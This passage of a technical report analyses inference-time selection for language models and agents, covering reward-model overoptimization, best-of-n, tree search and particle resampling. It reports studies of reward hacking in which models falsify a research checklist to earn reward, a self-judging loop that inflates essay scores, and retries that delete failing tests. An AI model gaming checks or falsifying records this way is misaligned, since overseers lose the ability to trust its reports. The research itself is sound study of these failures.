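Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how fast this happens. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, treating its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained much smaller "proxy" scorers on most of these labels. They then selected responses by proxy score and checked their gold scores. The main proposer was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on human demonstrations without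 rewards. They also trained copies of it by reinforcement learning against the same proxies.

They plotted the average gold score, R, against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original proposer, and set R to zero for the unaided proposer. These formulas fitted the results:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly errors reduce it. Both depend on the method and scorer. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

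Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gain from best-of-n then peaks at 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 candidates by the usual formula. At 60,000 candidates, or 10 nats, the gain is only 0.66, so sampling 400 times as many candidates loses a third of the benefit. Gao and colleagues tested best-of-n at 60,000 candidates after choosing the formula for the gain from data that went only up to 1,000, and it predicted the new results well.

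They also list the responses that one of their smaller proxies chose for a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Candidates drawn | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A hole drilled in rock to look for fossils | 0.90 | 0.27 |
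| 30,000 | A pothole that lets water in | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Between 10 and 100 candidates, the proxy score almost quadruples while the gold score falls below zero. The gold score later recovers, which shows that single questions don't follow the smooth average curve. In the last row, the gold model is also wrong, because it rates the pothole above the sponge, the correct answer to the riddle. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this further gap between the labels and what people want.

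Gao and colleagues think the true result falls mainly because of outputs unlike those the scorer was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the scorer may keep giving higher scores for length past the point where it helps. Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. A candidate that scores ten points above average is then, on average, only five points better than average, but a higher score still means a better answer on average.

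Larger proxies had a smaller β, so selection could be stronger before the gold score fell. A larger proposer gained less from selection but didn't over-optimize more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise or lower the gold score. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the results were much more similar, although reinforcement learning peaked at a somewhat higher gold score. A developer therefore can't avoid over-optimization by replacing training with selection, and using the same KL limit for both methods would allow very different amounts of over-optimization.

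Training without an explicit reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted the results of these methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality.

### Finding the best number of candidates

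*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on the harm an imperfect scorer can do. Let ε be the scorer's root-mean-square error on the proposer's ordinary outputs. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so it can raise the mean squared error by at most a factor of n, and the root-mean-square error by at most √n. On a scale from 0 to 1, a scorer with ε = 0.01 could have an error of 0.1 on the outputs that best-of-100 selects. With 10,000 candidates the bound reaches 1, the whole scale, and guarantees nothing. The paper also shows that in the worst case the loss from scorer errors does grow at about this rate.

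Drawing too few candidates also hurts, because the pool may contain no good answer. The system needs more candidates when good answers are rarer for the proposer. Huang and colleagues measure this rarity with a coefficient C, which compares the probabilities that an ideal system and the proposer give to the ideal system's answers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the ideal system by at most C/n + √n × ε. This bound is smallest when n is around (C/ε)^(2/3), so a more accurate scorer justifies more candidates. Even with that n, the remaining loss in bad cases shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's loss shrinks in proportion to ε. For ε = 0.001, these two quantities are 0.01 and 0.001. Well-tuned best-of-n does not have this disadvantage when every answer is either right or wrong.

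In practice, an operator knows neither C nor ε. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, look for the peak with measured data instead. Their method, HedgeTune, needs a sample of outputs with both the usual score and a trustworthy one, perhaps from people or from a model too expensive to run every time. It ranks the outputs by the usual score and records the true quality, r(u), at each position u between 0 and 1. As the previous section showed, best-of-n lands at position u with density n × u^(n−1). Averaging r(u) with these weights gives the expected true quality for any n, and the best n is where the slope of that average is zero:

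∫ r(u)(1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0, integrated from 0 to 1.

For example, let r(u) = u − u^100. True quality rises with the score through most of the range but falls sharply in the top few percent, reaching zero at the highest score. The average true quality is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100), which peaks at 0.82 when n = 10. It falls to 0.49 at n = 100, the same as for a single attempt, and to 0.09 at n = 1,000. The expected position on the score scale keeps rising as n grows, from 0.50 at n = 1 to 0.999 at n = 1,000.

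Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as n grows, the true quality either moves in one direction or turns exactly once, which would make the peak easy to find. They state it for any bounded measure of quality, but it doesn't hold that generally. Suppose the answers ranked in the bottom half by score are right, those from the 50th to the 99th percentile are wrong, those from the 99th to the 99.99th are right, and the top 0.01% are wrong. The chance of returning a right answer is then 51% with one candidate, 10% with ten, 94% with 500 and almost zero with 100,000. There is a single peak if quality rises with the score and then falls, as in the example above. That seems a reasonable assumption for averages over many questions, but the riddle shows how it can fail for a single question.

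One study simulated selection from 60,000 responses to a single prompt, with the relation between score and quality reversed in the top 5%. Once n reached about 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n. The study also trained small proxy scorers on preferences from a larger reward model, some with a quarter of the labels flipped. With some proxies, stronger selection raised true quality to a peak and then lowered it, and tuning could find that peak. When a proxy disagreed with the true score throughout, the best setting was no selection.

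### A more favourable verdict when win rate is the measure

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question how Huang and colleagues measured success. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, so the sizes of their scores mean little. Doubling every score does not change which output best-of-n picks, but it can greatly increase the squared error. Sriraman and Block instead count how often the scorer ranks two ordinary outputs in the wrong order, and they judge a method by its win rate against the unaided proposer. By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method can be. They add that tuned best-of-n also mostly outperformed the more complicated alternative in the experiments of Huang and colleagues.

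Both conclusions can be right, because win rate ignores the size of a loss. A slightly clumsy reply and a reply that deletes a customer's records each count as one defeat. Sriraman and Block show that a small scorer error by their measure does not guarantee a good average result. Their conclusion is reassuring for an operator who wants better prose, but the average used by Huang and colleagues is the safer guide for an agent whose rare failures do serious harm. Even by win rate, best-of-n over-optimizes when n is too large, so the favourable conclusion depends on choosing n well.

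### Making selection more cautious

Over-optimization is hard to avoid with best-of-n because one number, n, sets both how many candidates the system draws and how strongly it selects among them. Several methods separate the two. Huang and colleagues weight each candidate in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, give zero weight to candidates below it, and pick at random according to these weights. A separate setting limits the largest weight, so beyond a certain point extra candidates no longer make the selection more extreme. On GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, but the accuracy of this method didn't fall. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that penalises a selection rule for making outputs too many times likelier than the proposer does, and prove that its win rate doesn't decay with n. This is a form of pessimism, which in this field means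 trusting a score less where there is less evidence for it.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) apply pessimism to each answer separately. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The small network tends to be less accurate on unusual answers, so its error can be used to measure how unfamiliar an answer is. The system subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward model's score and returns the answer with the highest adjusted score. The title refers to curiosity, an older reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for the same kind of prediction error so that it explores.

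They tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and an open reward model. On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. With the caution penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512.

The paper's other results suggest that much of the benefit had little to do with the reward model. Choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward score gave 80.3% at 512 candidates. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the accuracy of the reward model's choices fell from 17.3% to 1.7% as n grew. Adding the penalty raised the final figure to 11.0%, but familiarity alone gave 22.1%, so using the reward score lowered accuracy on these tasks at large n.

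Majority voting also favours typical answers, and it can be combined with a learned score. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) finds that a vote weighted by each answer's score is often better than returning the top-scored answer, because one overrated answer can't win against many that agree. Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain from such a vote with their step-trained scorer, probably because it had fewer large errors to correct. Voting works only where the system can tell that two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and hard for patches or essays.

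All of these precautions may discard good but unusual answers. On one trigonometry problem from Lightman and colleagues, only 0.1% of the proposer's attempts were correct, yet their step-trained scorer picked out a correct one from 1,860 attempts. A majority vote would almost certainly have missed it, and a strong penalty on unfamiliar answers might have as well. An operator can therefore search for rare solutions when the verifier is reliable, but with a weak scorer must give up most of them to avoid rare mistakes that score just as well.

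## Selecting at every step: tree search and particle methods

Best-of-n chooses among finished outputs. When an agent's task takes many actions, a system can also choose at each step by sampling a few possible next actions, keeping the most promising and continuing from there. Tree search does this by exploring branches and returning to earlier points. Particle methods run many attempts side by side and, partway through, replace weak attempts with copies of strong ones. For the same number of samples, both can move a model much further from its usual behaviour than best-of-n can.

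### One iteration of Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search is the search method in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. In its tree, nodes are board positions and branches are moves. For every branch the program stores the number of visits, the average value found below it, and the proposer's probability for that action. *AlphaViT* (2024), which adapts AlphaZero to several games and board sizes, describes the steps of an iteration:

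1. **Select.** From the current state, the program keeps taking the action with the highest score until it reaches a state it hasn't evaluated.
2. **Expand.** It adds that state to the tree, with the proposer's probabilities for the actions available there.
3. **Evaluate.** A value function scores the new state.
4. **Update.** The program adds one visit to every branch on the path and includes the new value in each branch's average.

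After a fixed number of iterations, the program takes the action it visited most often. AlphaZero ran 800 iterations per search in training, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

The score in the first step weighs the estimated value against the proposer's own probability. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) gives it as

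score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the action's average value so far, P is the proposer's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to the state, and c is a constant. The second term is large for actions that the proposer favours and the search has rarely tried.

Suppose an agent is fixing the program that crashes on empty files. The proposer gives a probability of 60% to hiding the error message, 30% to checking for an empty file first, and 10% to rewriting the file reader. Suppose also that c is 1, untried actions have value zero, and the initial state starts with one visit.

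| Iteration | Score: hide error | Score: check file | Score: rewrite reader | Branch taken | Value found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Hide | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.14 | Hide | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.17 | Check | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Check | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 1.02 | 0.22 | Check | |

The search first tries the proposer's top-ranked action. In the second iteration, it goes one action further down the same branch and finds a worse state, which lowers the branch's average to 0.15. The file check then scores slightly higher than that branch, so the search tries it next. The result is good, so the following visits go there too.

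### How the constant limits the search

Each visit to an action lowers the second term of its score, so over many iterations the scores become roughly equal. Let u be this common score and let λ be c/√N. With many visits, the second term is close to λP divided by the action's share of the visits. Setting every score equal to u gives

share of visits ≈ λP / (u − Q),

with u chosen so that the shares add up to one. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) shows that these shares approximate the solution to a problem like the one behind the tilted distribution, which is to maximise expected value minus a penalty for departing from the proposer. Here λ is the strength of the penalty, and the KL divergence runs from the proposer to the search instead of the other way round. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out that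 the exact solution makes all the scores equal, and computes it directly.

In the example, suppose the values settle at 0.15 for hiding the error, 0.8 for the file check and 0.3 for the rewrite. After 100 iterations with c = 1, the formula gives the file check 89% of the visits. With c = 20, the file check gets only 37% and hiding the error gets 53%. The program then hides the error, which is what the proposer would most often have done anyway. However, λ shrinks as N grows, and after 10,000 iterations with c = 20, the file check has 80% of the visits. A limit on c therefore does little unless the operator also limits the number of iterations. AlphaZero-style programs often let c grow slowly. In the settings from *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020), c starts at 2.5 and reaches about 3.2 after 20,000 visits.

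The rule also makes the search slow to try actions with a low prior probability. An untried action scores c × P × √N, so with c = 1 and P = 0.001, it takes about 640,000 iterations to overtake an action with a value of 0.8. A search of 800 iterations would never try it, however good it was.

Language models complicate this because an agent can write any command, and no program can list every possible command with its probability. Agents usually sample a few actions at each state and search among those. *SWE-Search* omits P from its selection rule, so the proposer influences the search only through the actions it samples. Each node allows at most three expansions, and the number of samples limits how far the search can depart from the proposer more directly than the constant does.

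### How selection compounds over many steps

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the proposer gets each step right 90% of the time, and any mistake makes the attempt fail. A single attempt succeeds about three times in 100,000. With a perfect scorer, best-of-4 over finished attempts succeeds about once in 10,000. Best-of-4 at every step fails only if all four candidates are wrong at some step, so it completes the task 99% of the time. Both methods sample 400 actions. Step-level selection discards a mistake immediately and keeps the good steps before it, while best-of-n over finished attempts needs one attempt with no mistakes.

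The limits on how far selection can move the model compound over steps in the same way. The probability of a whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If best-of-4 makes each action at most four times as likely, it can make a sequence of 100 actions at most 4^100 (about 10^60) times as likely. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the KL bounds add. Best-of-4 has a bound of 0.64 nats per step, or about 64 nats over 100 steps. Best-of-n over whole attempts would need about 10^28 samples to have the same bound.

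Step-level best-of-4 can still raise the probability of a single action in a given state by at most a factor of four. It can raise the probability of a sequence by much more, which matters if the harm comes from a plan instead of one bad command. For example, if the proposer takes each step of a ten-step sequence a quarter of the time, it completes the sequence unaided about once in a million tasks. If the scorer favours every step, step-level best-of-4 completes it about 2% of the time. Best-of-4 over whole attempts completes it at most four times in a million.

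Real systems usually stay well below these upper bounds. One reason is that the candidates often repeat each other. If the proposer gives one action 95% of the probability and another 5%, best-of-4 moves the distribution by at most 0.12 nats, even if the scorer prefers the rare action. A hundred such steps add up to at most 12 nats, rather than the 64 that the bound allows. The scorer may also be unable to tell the candidates apart, in which case the choice is random and the proposer's distribution doesn't change. Many systems also select only a few times per task, and best-of-5 at each of five steps has a bound of about 4 nats.

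Errors compound too. If the scorer leaves a wrong action in place at 1% of the steps in the 100-step task, the success rate falls from 99% to 37%, and at 3% it falls to 5%.

### Tree search for web and software agents

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, tested step-level selection on working copies of shopping, forum and other websites. They used best-first search, which is simpler than Monte Carlo tree search. The program keeps a queue of states it has reached, expands the one with the highest score, and stops when a score passes a threshold or it has examined 20 states. To expand a state, it samples 20 outputs from the proposer and tries the five most common actions. For the value function, they asked GPT-4o whether the task had succeeded (1), had failed but was on the way to success (0.5), or had simply failed (0), and averaged the scores over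 20 samples.

With GPT-4o also as the proposer, search raised success from 18.9% to 26.4% on the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena, many of which involve images, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the 812 tasks of WebArena. These runs allowed five actions per task. Without search, GPT-4o reached only 19.8% on VisualWebArena even with 30 actions, so allowing more actions helped much less than search. Search also raised the success of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a weaker open model, from 7.6% to 16.7% on VisualWebArena. Both proposers are chat models rather than base models, and the scores are two years old, but comparing runs with and without search still isolates what search added.

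Koh and colleagues also compared tree search with reranking (best-of-n over finished attempts), using the same value function for both. On a subset of 200 tasks, GPT-4o solved 24.5% without search. Reranking levelled off at about 30% after seven attempts. Tree search reached 32.0% when it examined up to five states per search, which took roughly as much computation as five whole attempts, and 37.0% with 20 states. These results are direct evidence that selecting during a task can work better than selecting at the end.

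For software, SWE-Search reports that GPT-4o solved 25.7% of 300 bug-fixing problems from SWE-bench Lite in single runs and 31.0% with search. All four other models also improved. The paper gives a mean relative gain of 23%, but its table appears to divide each gain by the score after search. Dividing by the score before search, as is usual, gives about 30%. Since the baseline is a single run and the search allows up to 100 iterations, the comparison doesn't establish that tree search is better than best-of-n with the same computing budget.

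Part of this gain came from feedback. When the value function gives a state a low score, it also writes an explanation, which the agent sees when it tries again from the parent state. In one run, the agent declared the task finished after its fix passed its tests, but the value function gave a low score because the tests missed some cases. The agent then wrote new tests, which failed, and found a correct fix. Such feedback changes the prompt, so later candidates no longer come from the proposer's original distribution. The n-fold limit then holds relative to the model with the new prompt, which may behave quite differently.

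Without feedback, the agent often repeated nearly the same actions when it returned to a state. *Inference-Time Scaling of Software Agents Via Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2025) gives this lack of variety as a reason why the benefit of more search levels off, and says that it persists even with feedback. The SWE-Search results fit this explanation. With GPT-4o, the system solved 31.0% of problems and had a correct solution among up to five final candidates for 34.0%. Always choosing a correct candidate when there was one would have added only three percentage points, so further progress depended on generating different solutions.

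### Resampling parallel attempts

Sequential Monte Carlo, the main particle method, avoids exploring one branch at a time. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, use it to steer models that they can query but not train. Their target is the tilted distribution from earlier in the report, applied to whole attempts, which is also the target of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They approximate it as follows:

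1. They run the frozen model on training tasks and record the rewards.
2. They train a smaller model to predict, from any point in an attempt, how much reward is still to come.
3. On a new task, they start N attempts in parallel, each with the same weight.
4. As the attempts proceed, they multiply each weight by exp(V(new) − V(old) + r/β), where V is the value before and after the latest step, r is the reward already received at the old state, and β is the strength of the KL penalty.
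5. At chosen steps, they draw N attempts from the current set, with replacement and in proportion to the weights. Strong attempts tend to get copied and weak ones to disappear. The weights then become equal again and the attempts continue.

In theory, V(s) is the logarithm of the average of exp(future reward/β) over everything the frozen model might do from state s, where future reward includes the reward at s. If these values are exact, the weighted attempts approach the tilted distribution as N grows. In practice, Hwang and colleagues train the smaller model on ordinary future reward from one attempt per task, which takes less compute and worked about as well.

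The choice of β matters a lot. In one of the paper's examples, the value function scored an attempt that had found a suitable product at 0.6 and one that had gone back to the search page at 0.1. If these scores are expected rewards and β is 1, the first attempt is only about 1.6 times as likely to be copied as the second. With β = 0.1, it is about 150 times as likely. The paper lists a temperature of 1, but the researchers also report adjusting it after training, so the strength of selection in the experiments is uncertain.

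The method was tested in three simulated environments. In WebShop, the agent buys a product that matches a description, and a partial match earns partial reward. In SciWorld, it carries out elementary science experiments and earns points for completing stages. In TextCraft, it crafts an item by following a chain of recipes and earns one point only if it finishes. The programs resampled once per task in WebShop and TextCraft and twice in SciWorld. The scores in the table are from a standard prompt that has the model write its reasoning before each action.

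| Environment | Proposer | One attempt | Best-of-15 | Agentic Monte Carlo, 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.159 | 0.562 | 0.625 |
| WebShop | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.013 | 0.311 | 0.347 |
| SciWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
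| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.102 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
| TextCraft | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Resampling beat best-of-15 in eight of the nine comparisons, but in most of them, most of the improvement over a single attempt came from having 15 attempts to choose from. Both methods made the final choice using the environment's own reward, which an operator often won't have. Hwang and colleagues suggest returning the attempt with the largest weight when that reward is unavailable, but the results would then also depend on the value function's errors at the end of the task. They ran the OpenAI models without their built-in reasoning, so the single-attempt scores probably understate what those models can do.

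GPT-5.1 did worse with resampling on TextCraft. Hwang and colleagues think its short, confident attempts left little room for improvement and gave the value function too little variety to learn from, so the system discarded some good attempts. Resampling can discard good attempts even when the values are perfect. Suppose one of two attempts is certain to succeed and the other is certain to fail. Best-of-2 always succeeds. If β is 1, each resampling draw picks the good attempt 73% of the time, so both draws miss it 7% of the time. Resampling more often creates more chances to lose good attempts, and on TextCraft, resampling four times did worse than resampling once or twice.

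### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Hwang and colleagues compared their method with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of attempts at each task and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The fairest comparison uses one small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, as the proposer, the basis of the value function and the model that GRPO trains.

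| Qwen-2.5-3B on SciWorld | Score | Training cost | Cost of running the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO, one attempt | 0.182 | $395 | $5 |
| GRPO, best-of-20 | 0.187 | $395 | $50 |
| Agentic Monte Carlo, 5 attempts | 0.133 | $148 | $47 |
| Agentic Monte Carlo, 20 attempts | 0.216 | $148 | $211 |

Selection did worse than the GRPO model with five attempts but better with 20. Best-of-20 barely helped the GRPO model itself, because training had left little variety between its attempts. Selection was cheaper to set up, but running it with 20 attempts cost about 40 times as much as one attempt by the GRPO model. GRPO would have been cheaper overall by the second run of the test.

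The margin over GRPO also depends on how good the GRPO baseline was. Hwang and colleagues trained it themselves for two passes over the data, after removing a leak that had put 30% of the test tasks into the training set. A longer or better-tuned run might have scored higher. Their method, with 25 attempts, scored higher than the GRPO results other researchers had published for the same model.

They also report 0.518 with GPT-5.1 as the proposer and only five attempts, against 0.183 for a Qwen-2.5-7B model trained with GRPO. This shows a practical advantage of the method, which works even with models that only their developer can train. But it is weak evidence for comparing selection with training, since GPT-5.1 was already a much stronger model.

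The proposer's weights stay fixed, but the value function still learns from outcomes, in the form of rewards from the same environment. It can also transfer between proposers. With a value function trained only on Llama's attempts, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.467 on WebShop, compared with 0.403 using best-of-15 and 0.488 using a value function trained on its own attempts.

### How accurate the scorer must be

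Tree search relies on its scorer more heavily than reranking does, because a bad score early on can remove a good solution before the system has written it. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated scorers that give the true score with a set probability and otherwise reverse it. CodeLlama-13B, a small coding model, proposed solutions to database query and grade-school mathematics tasks. Tree search consistently did worse than reranking when the scorer was at most 80% accurate. At 90%, its performance rose sharply and it began to do better than reranking.

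Scorers built from real models didn't deliver that advantage. On the Spider database benchmark, GPT-3.5 gave the correct query of a pair the higher score 67% of the time, rising to 90% when it was shown the results of running the queries. Even with the results, tree search solved 66.0% of the problems and reranking 67.0%. With the best scorer, tree search solved 67.5% and reranking 70.3%. Tree search did better only with a perfect scorer, solving 76.2% to reranking's 71.0%. It also took at least 10 to 20 times as long, mainly because it completed each partial program several times to score it.

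The 90% threshold probably doesn't carry over directly to other tasks. Koh and colleagues saw tree search beat reranking with a scorer that was far from perfect, perhaps because it could see the web page that each action produced and because early mistakes on a website are hard to repair. But a better scorer still helped a good deal. On their 200 tasks, search solved 28.5% with one GPT-4o judgement per state, 37.0% with the average of 20 judgements, and 43.5% with the benchmark's true reward, which gives credit only for finished tasks.

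Newer results from Hwang and colleagues also indicate that the scorer's accuracy matters more than the search procedure. With a trained value function, resampling beat best-of-15 in eight of nine comparisons. When they replaced that function with a model prompted to estimate the value, resampling won four, lost four and tied one. In these experiments, step-level selection was reliably useful only when the scorer had been trained on outcomes.

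### Returning to earlier states

SWE-Search keeps versions of the code in a tree, much as git does, so that it can undo edits during a search. Particle methods also need saved versions, because copying an attempt means copying the environment it has changed.

Restoring files may not return an agent to an earlier state, because an agent with a live command line can also start processes, install packages or change a database, and a history of the code doesn't record these effects. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025) classifies SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold, as an environment whose intermediate states can't be saved and restored. Whether a bug-fixing task allows tree search therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the task.

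If the program can't save a state but can restart, it can return to that state by replaying its actions. Koh and colleagues reset the website and repeat every action that led to the state they want, because the browser's back button may lose text already typed into a form. Replaying takes longer as the path grows, and it works only if the site responds the same way each time. Li lists web navigation as sometimes deterministic and sometimes not. On a live shop, for example, an item might sell out between the first visit and the replay.

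Exploration can also do harm in branches that the agent later abandons. In Koh and colleagues' method, each search can try five actions from each of up to 20 states, or about 100 actions, before the agent commits to one path. The limits on selection cover only the path the agent returns, so they don't cover an order it placed on an abandoned branch. Koh and colleagues suggest a classifier that blocks irreversible actions before the agent tries them. Blocking actions this way is easier in tree search than in reranking, because reranking runs every attempt to the end before scoring it.

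Another option is a world model, a learned model that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. The agent can then search among predicted states and act only once it has chosen. The predicted test reports in *SWE-World* are a narrow example, since they replace only one kind of response. Koh and colleagues propose world models for web agents but didn't test them. Prediction errors build up over a long plan. A world model that predicts each response correctly 95% of the time gets all of a 20-step plan right only 36% of the time. Searching with a world model also tends to find plans that succeed only because of the model's mistakes, just as best-of-n tends to find outputs that a scorer overrates.

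An agent that can't undo its actions and has no world model can still sample several actions at each step, score them, and carry out the best one. It can't explore what follows from each action, which rules out most tree search, but the bounds still compound because it selects at every step. Strong step-level selection is therefore still possible when actions are irreversible.

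## Repeated attempts and what is carried from one to the next

Most of the calculations so far assume that attempts don't affect each other and that the system discards everything except the winner. In practice, something usually carries over, such as a changed environment, earlier attempts in the context, a saved lesson or program, or new weights. What carries over affects how far behaviour can drift and what an operator would have to do to reverse the drift.

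### Retries in a live environment

When an agent retries a task on a live system until a check passes, every attempt, including the failed ones, may have sent emails, changed records or spent money. By the coverage formula, if 1% of attempts do some harm, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of doing harm at least once. If the same 100 attempts ran in isolated copies and the operator applied only the winning attempt to the live system, the risk would be 1%, provided that harmful attempts score no better than harmless ones.

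Stopping at the first success reduces the risk, but mainly on easy tasks. Suppose again that 1% of attempts do harm, whether or not they succeed. An agent that succeeds on one attempt in ten has about a 9% chance of doing harm by the time it stops. If it succeeds on one attempt in a hundred, the chance is about 50%. The check for success may also miss the harm, since a test of the code doesn't cover emails the agent sent along the way.

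Each attempt also changes the conditions for the next. If the second attempt deletes a failing test, the third may pass for that reason alone. The attempts then no longer come from one fixed distribution, so the n-fold cap on best-of-n doesn't apply.

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI models a simulated task with a checklist of research steps that the models could no longer complete. The only way to earn a high reward was to edit the checklist so that the work looked finished. GPT-4o did this in about 0.2% of independent attempts, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini never did it in 10,000. At GPT-4o's rate, a hundred live attempts would have an 18% chance of producing at least one falsified checklist. Although independent retries don't change the model, the falsified file would stay in place until someone found it.

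### Feedback in the context

A program can also show the model its earlier attempts, with scores or comments, before asking for another. Two methods from 2023 made this popular. In Self-Refine, a model criticises its own draft and then revises it. In Reflexion, an agent that has failed writes notes on what went wrong and reads them before the next try. The model's weights don't change, and the effect ends when the operator clears the context.

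With feedback, models can find strategies that they almost never find through independent sampling. McKee-Reid and colleagues showed models their reward after each low-scoring attempt, then had them reflect on how to improve and try again in the same context. GPT-4o-mini falsified the checklist in 2% of these runs. It had never done so in 10,000 independent attempts, so its rate without feedback is probably below 0.03%, and with ten independent attempts it would falsify the checklist in less than 0.3% of runs. Other models reached rates of up to 97%, and the more capable ones needed fewer rounds. The task offered no honest way to score well, so the results show how well feedback helps models find an exploit when nothing else works. They are weak evidence of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

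In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found a milder problem on a task that did have an honest solution. They had one model act as both author and judge for 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay against a rubric and wrote comments, and the author revised it. Three people then rated each version without seeing the others. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings and stayed high, while the human ratings fell in the last round. The program always passed on the latest draft instead of selecting among drafts.

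The shared history seems to have been the cause. A second copy of the judge, which saw one essay at a time, gave scores close to the human ones. When the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap between the judge and the humans was no longer statistically significant. An operator can therefore reduce the problem easily by using a judge with a fresh context. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but human ratings of its later drafts were rising, so a better model may be less prone to this.

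It is less clear that models in such loops learn from the scores themselves. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, put all earlier answers and their numerical scores into the prompt and found that answers improved as the context grew, even when the model produced its own scores. They call this in-context reinforcement learning. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested this explanation on four benchmarks with six models. The improvement stayed almost the same when they flipped, randomised or removed the scores. It also stayed the same when the prompt told the model to reason about the rewards. They conclude that the earlier attempts work mostly as examples.

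If that is right, improvement over several rounds is weak evidence that a model is optimizing a score, though the loop as a whole can still optimize it. McKee-Reid and colleagues' program stopped at the first attempt with a high enough reward, which selects for reward even if the model ignores the number. The prompt also included a written statement that the model needed to do better, which may have mattered more than the score.

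### Prompts and lessons saved because they worked

An operator can keep what worked and use it on later tasks. GEPA, a method from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, does this with prompts:

1. It starts with a simple prompt and scores it on a set of validation tasks.
2. It picks a prompt to improve from those that hold the best score on at least one validation task, favouring prompts that lead on many. This keeps specialised prompts in the pool even if their average is poor.
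3. It runs that prompt on a few training tasks. A model reads the transcripts, scores and error messages, and rewrites the prompt.
4. If the new version does better on the same few tasks, it joins the pool and gets scored on the validation set.
5. When the budget runs out, the prompt with the best average on the validation set wins.

The gains can rival those from training. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, including mathematics and questions that require searching several documents. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task. With the open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA outperformed it by 6% on average and by up to 20%, with as few as one thirty-fifth as many attempts. One likely reason is that GEPA can use error messages that explain a failure, while GRPO learns only from the score. The winning prompts also contain advice that is easy to state in words, such as telling the model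 to search for documents the first search missed.

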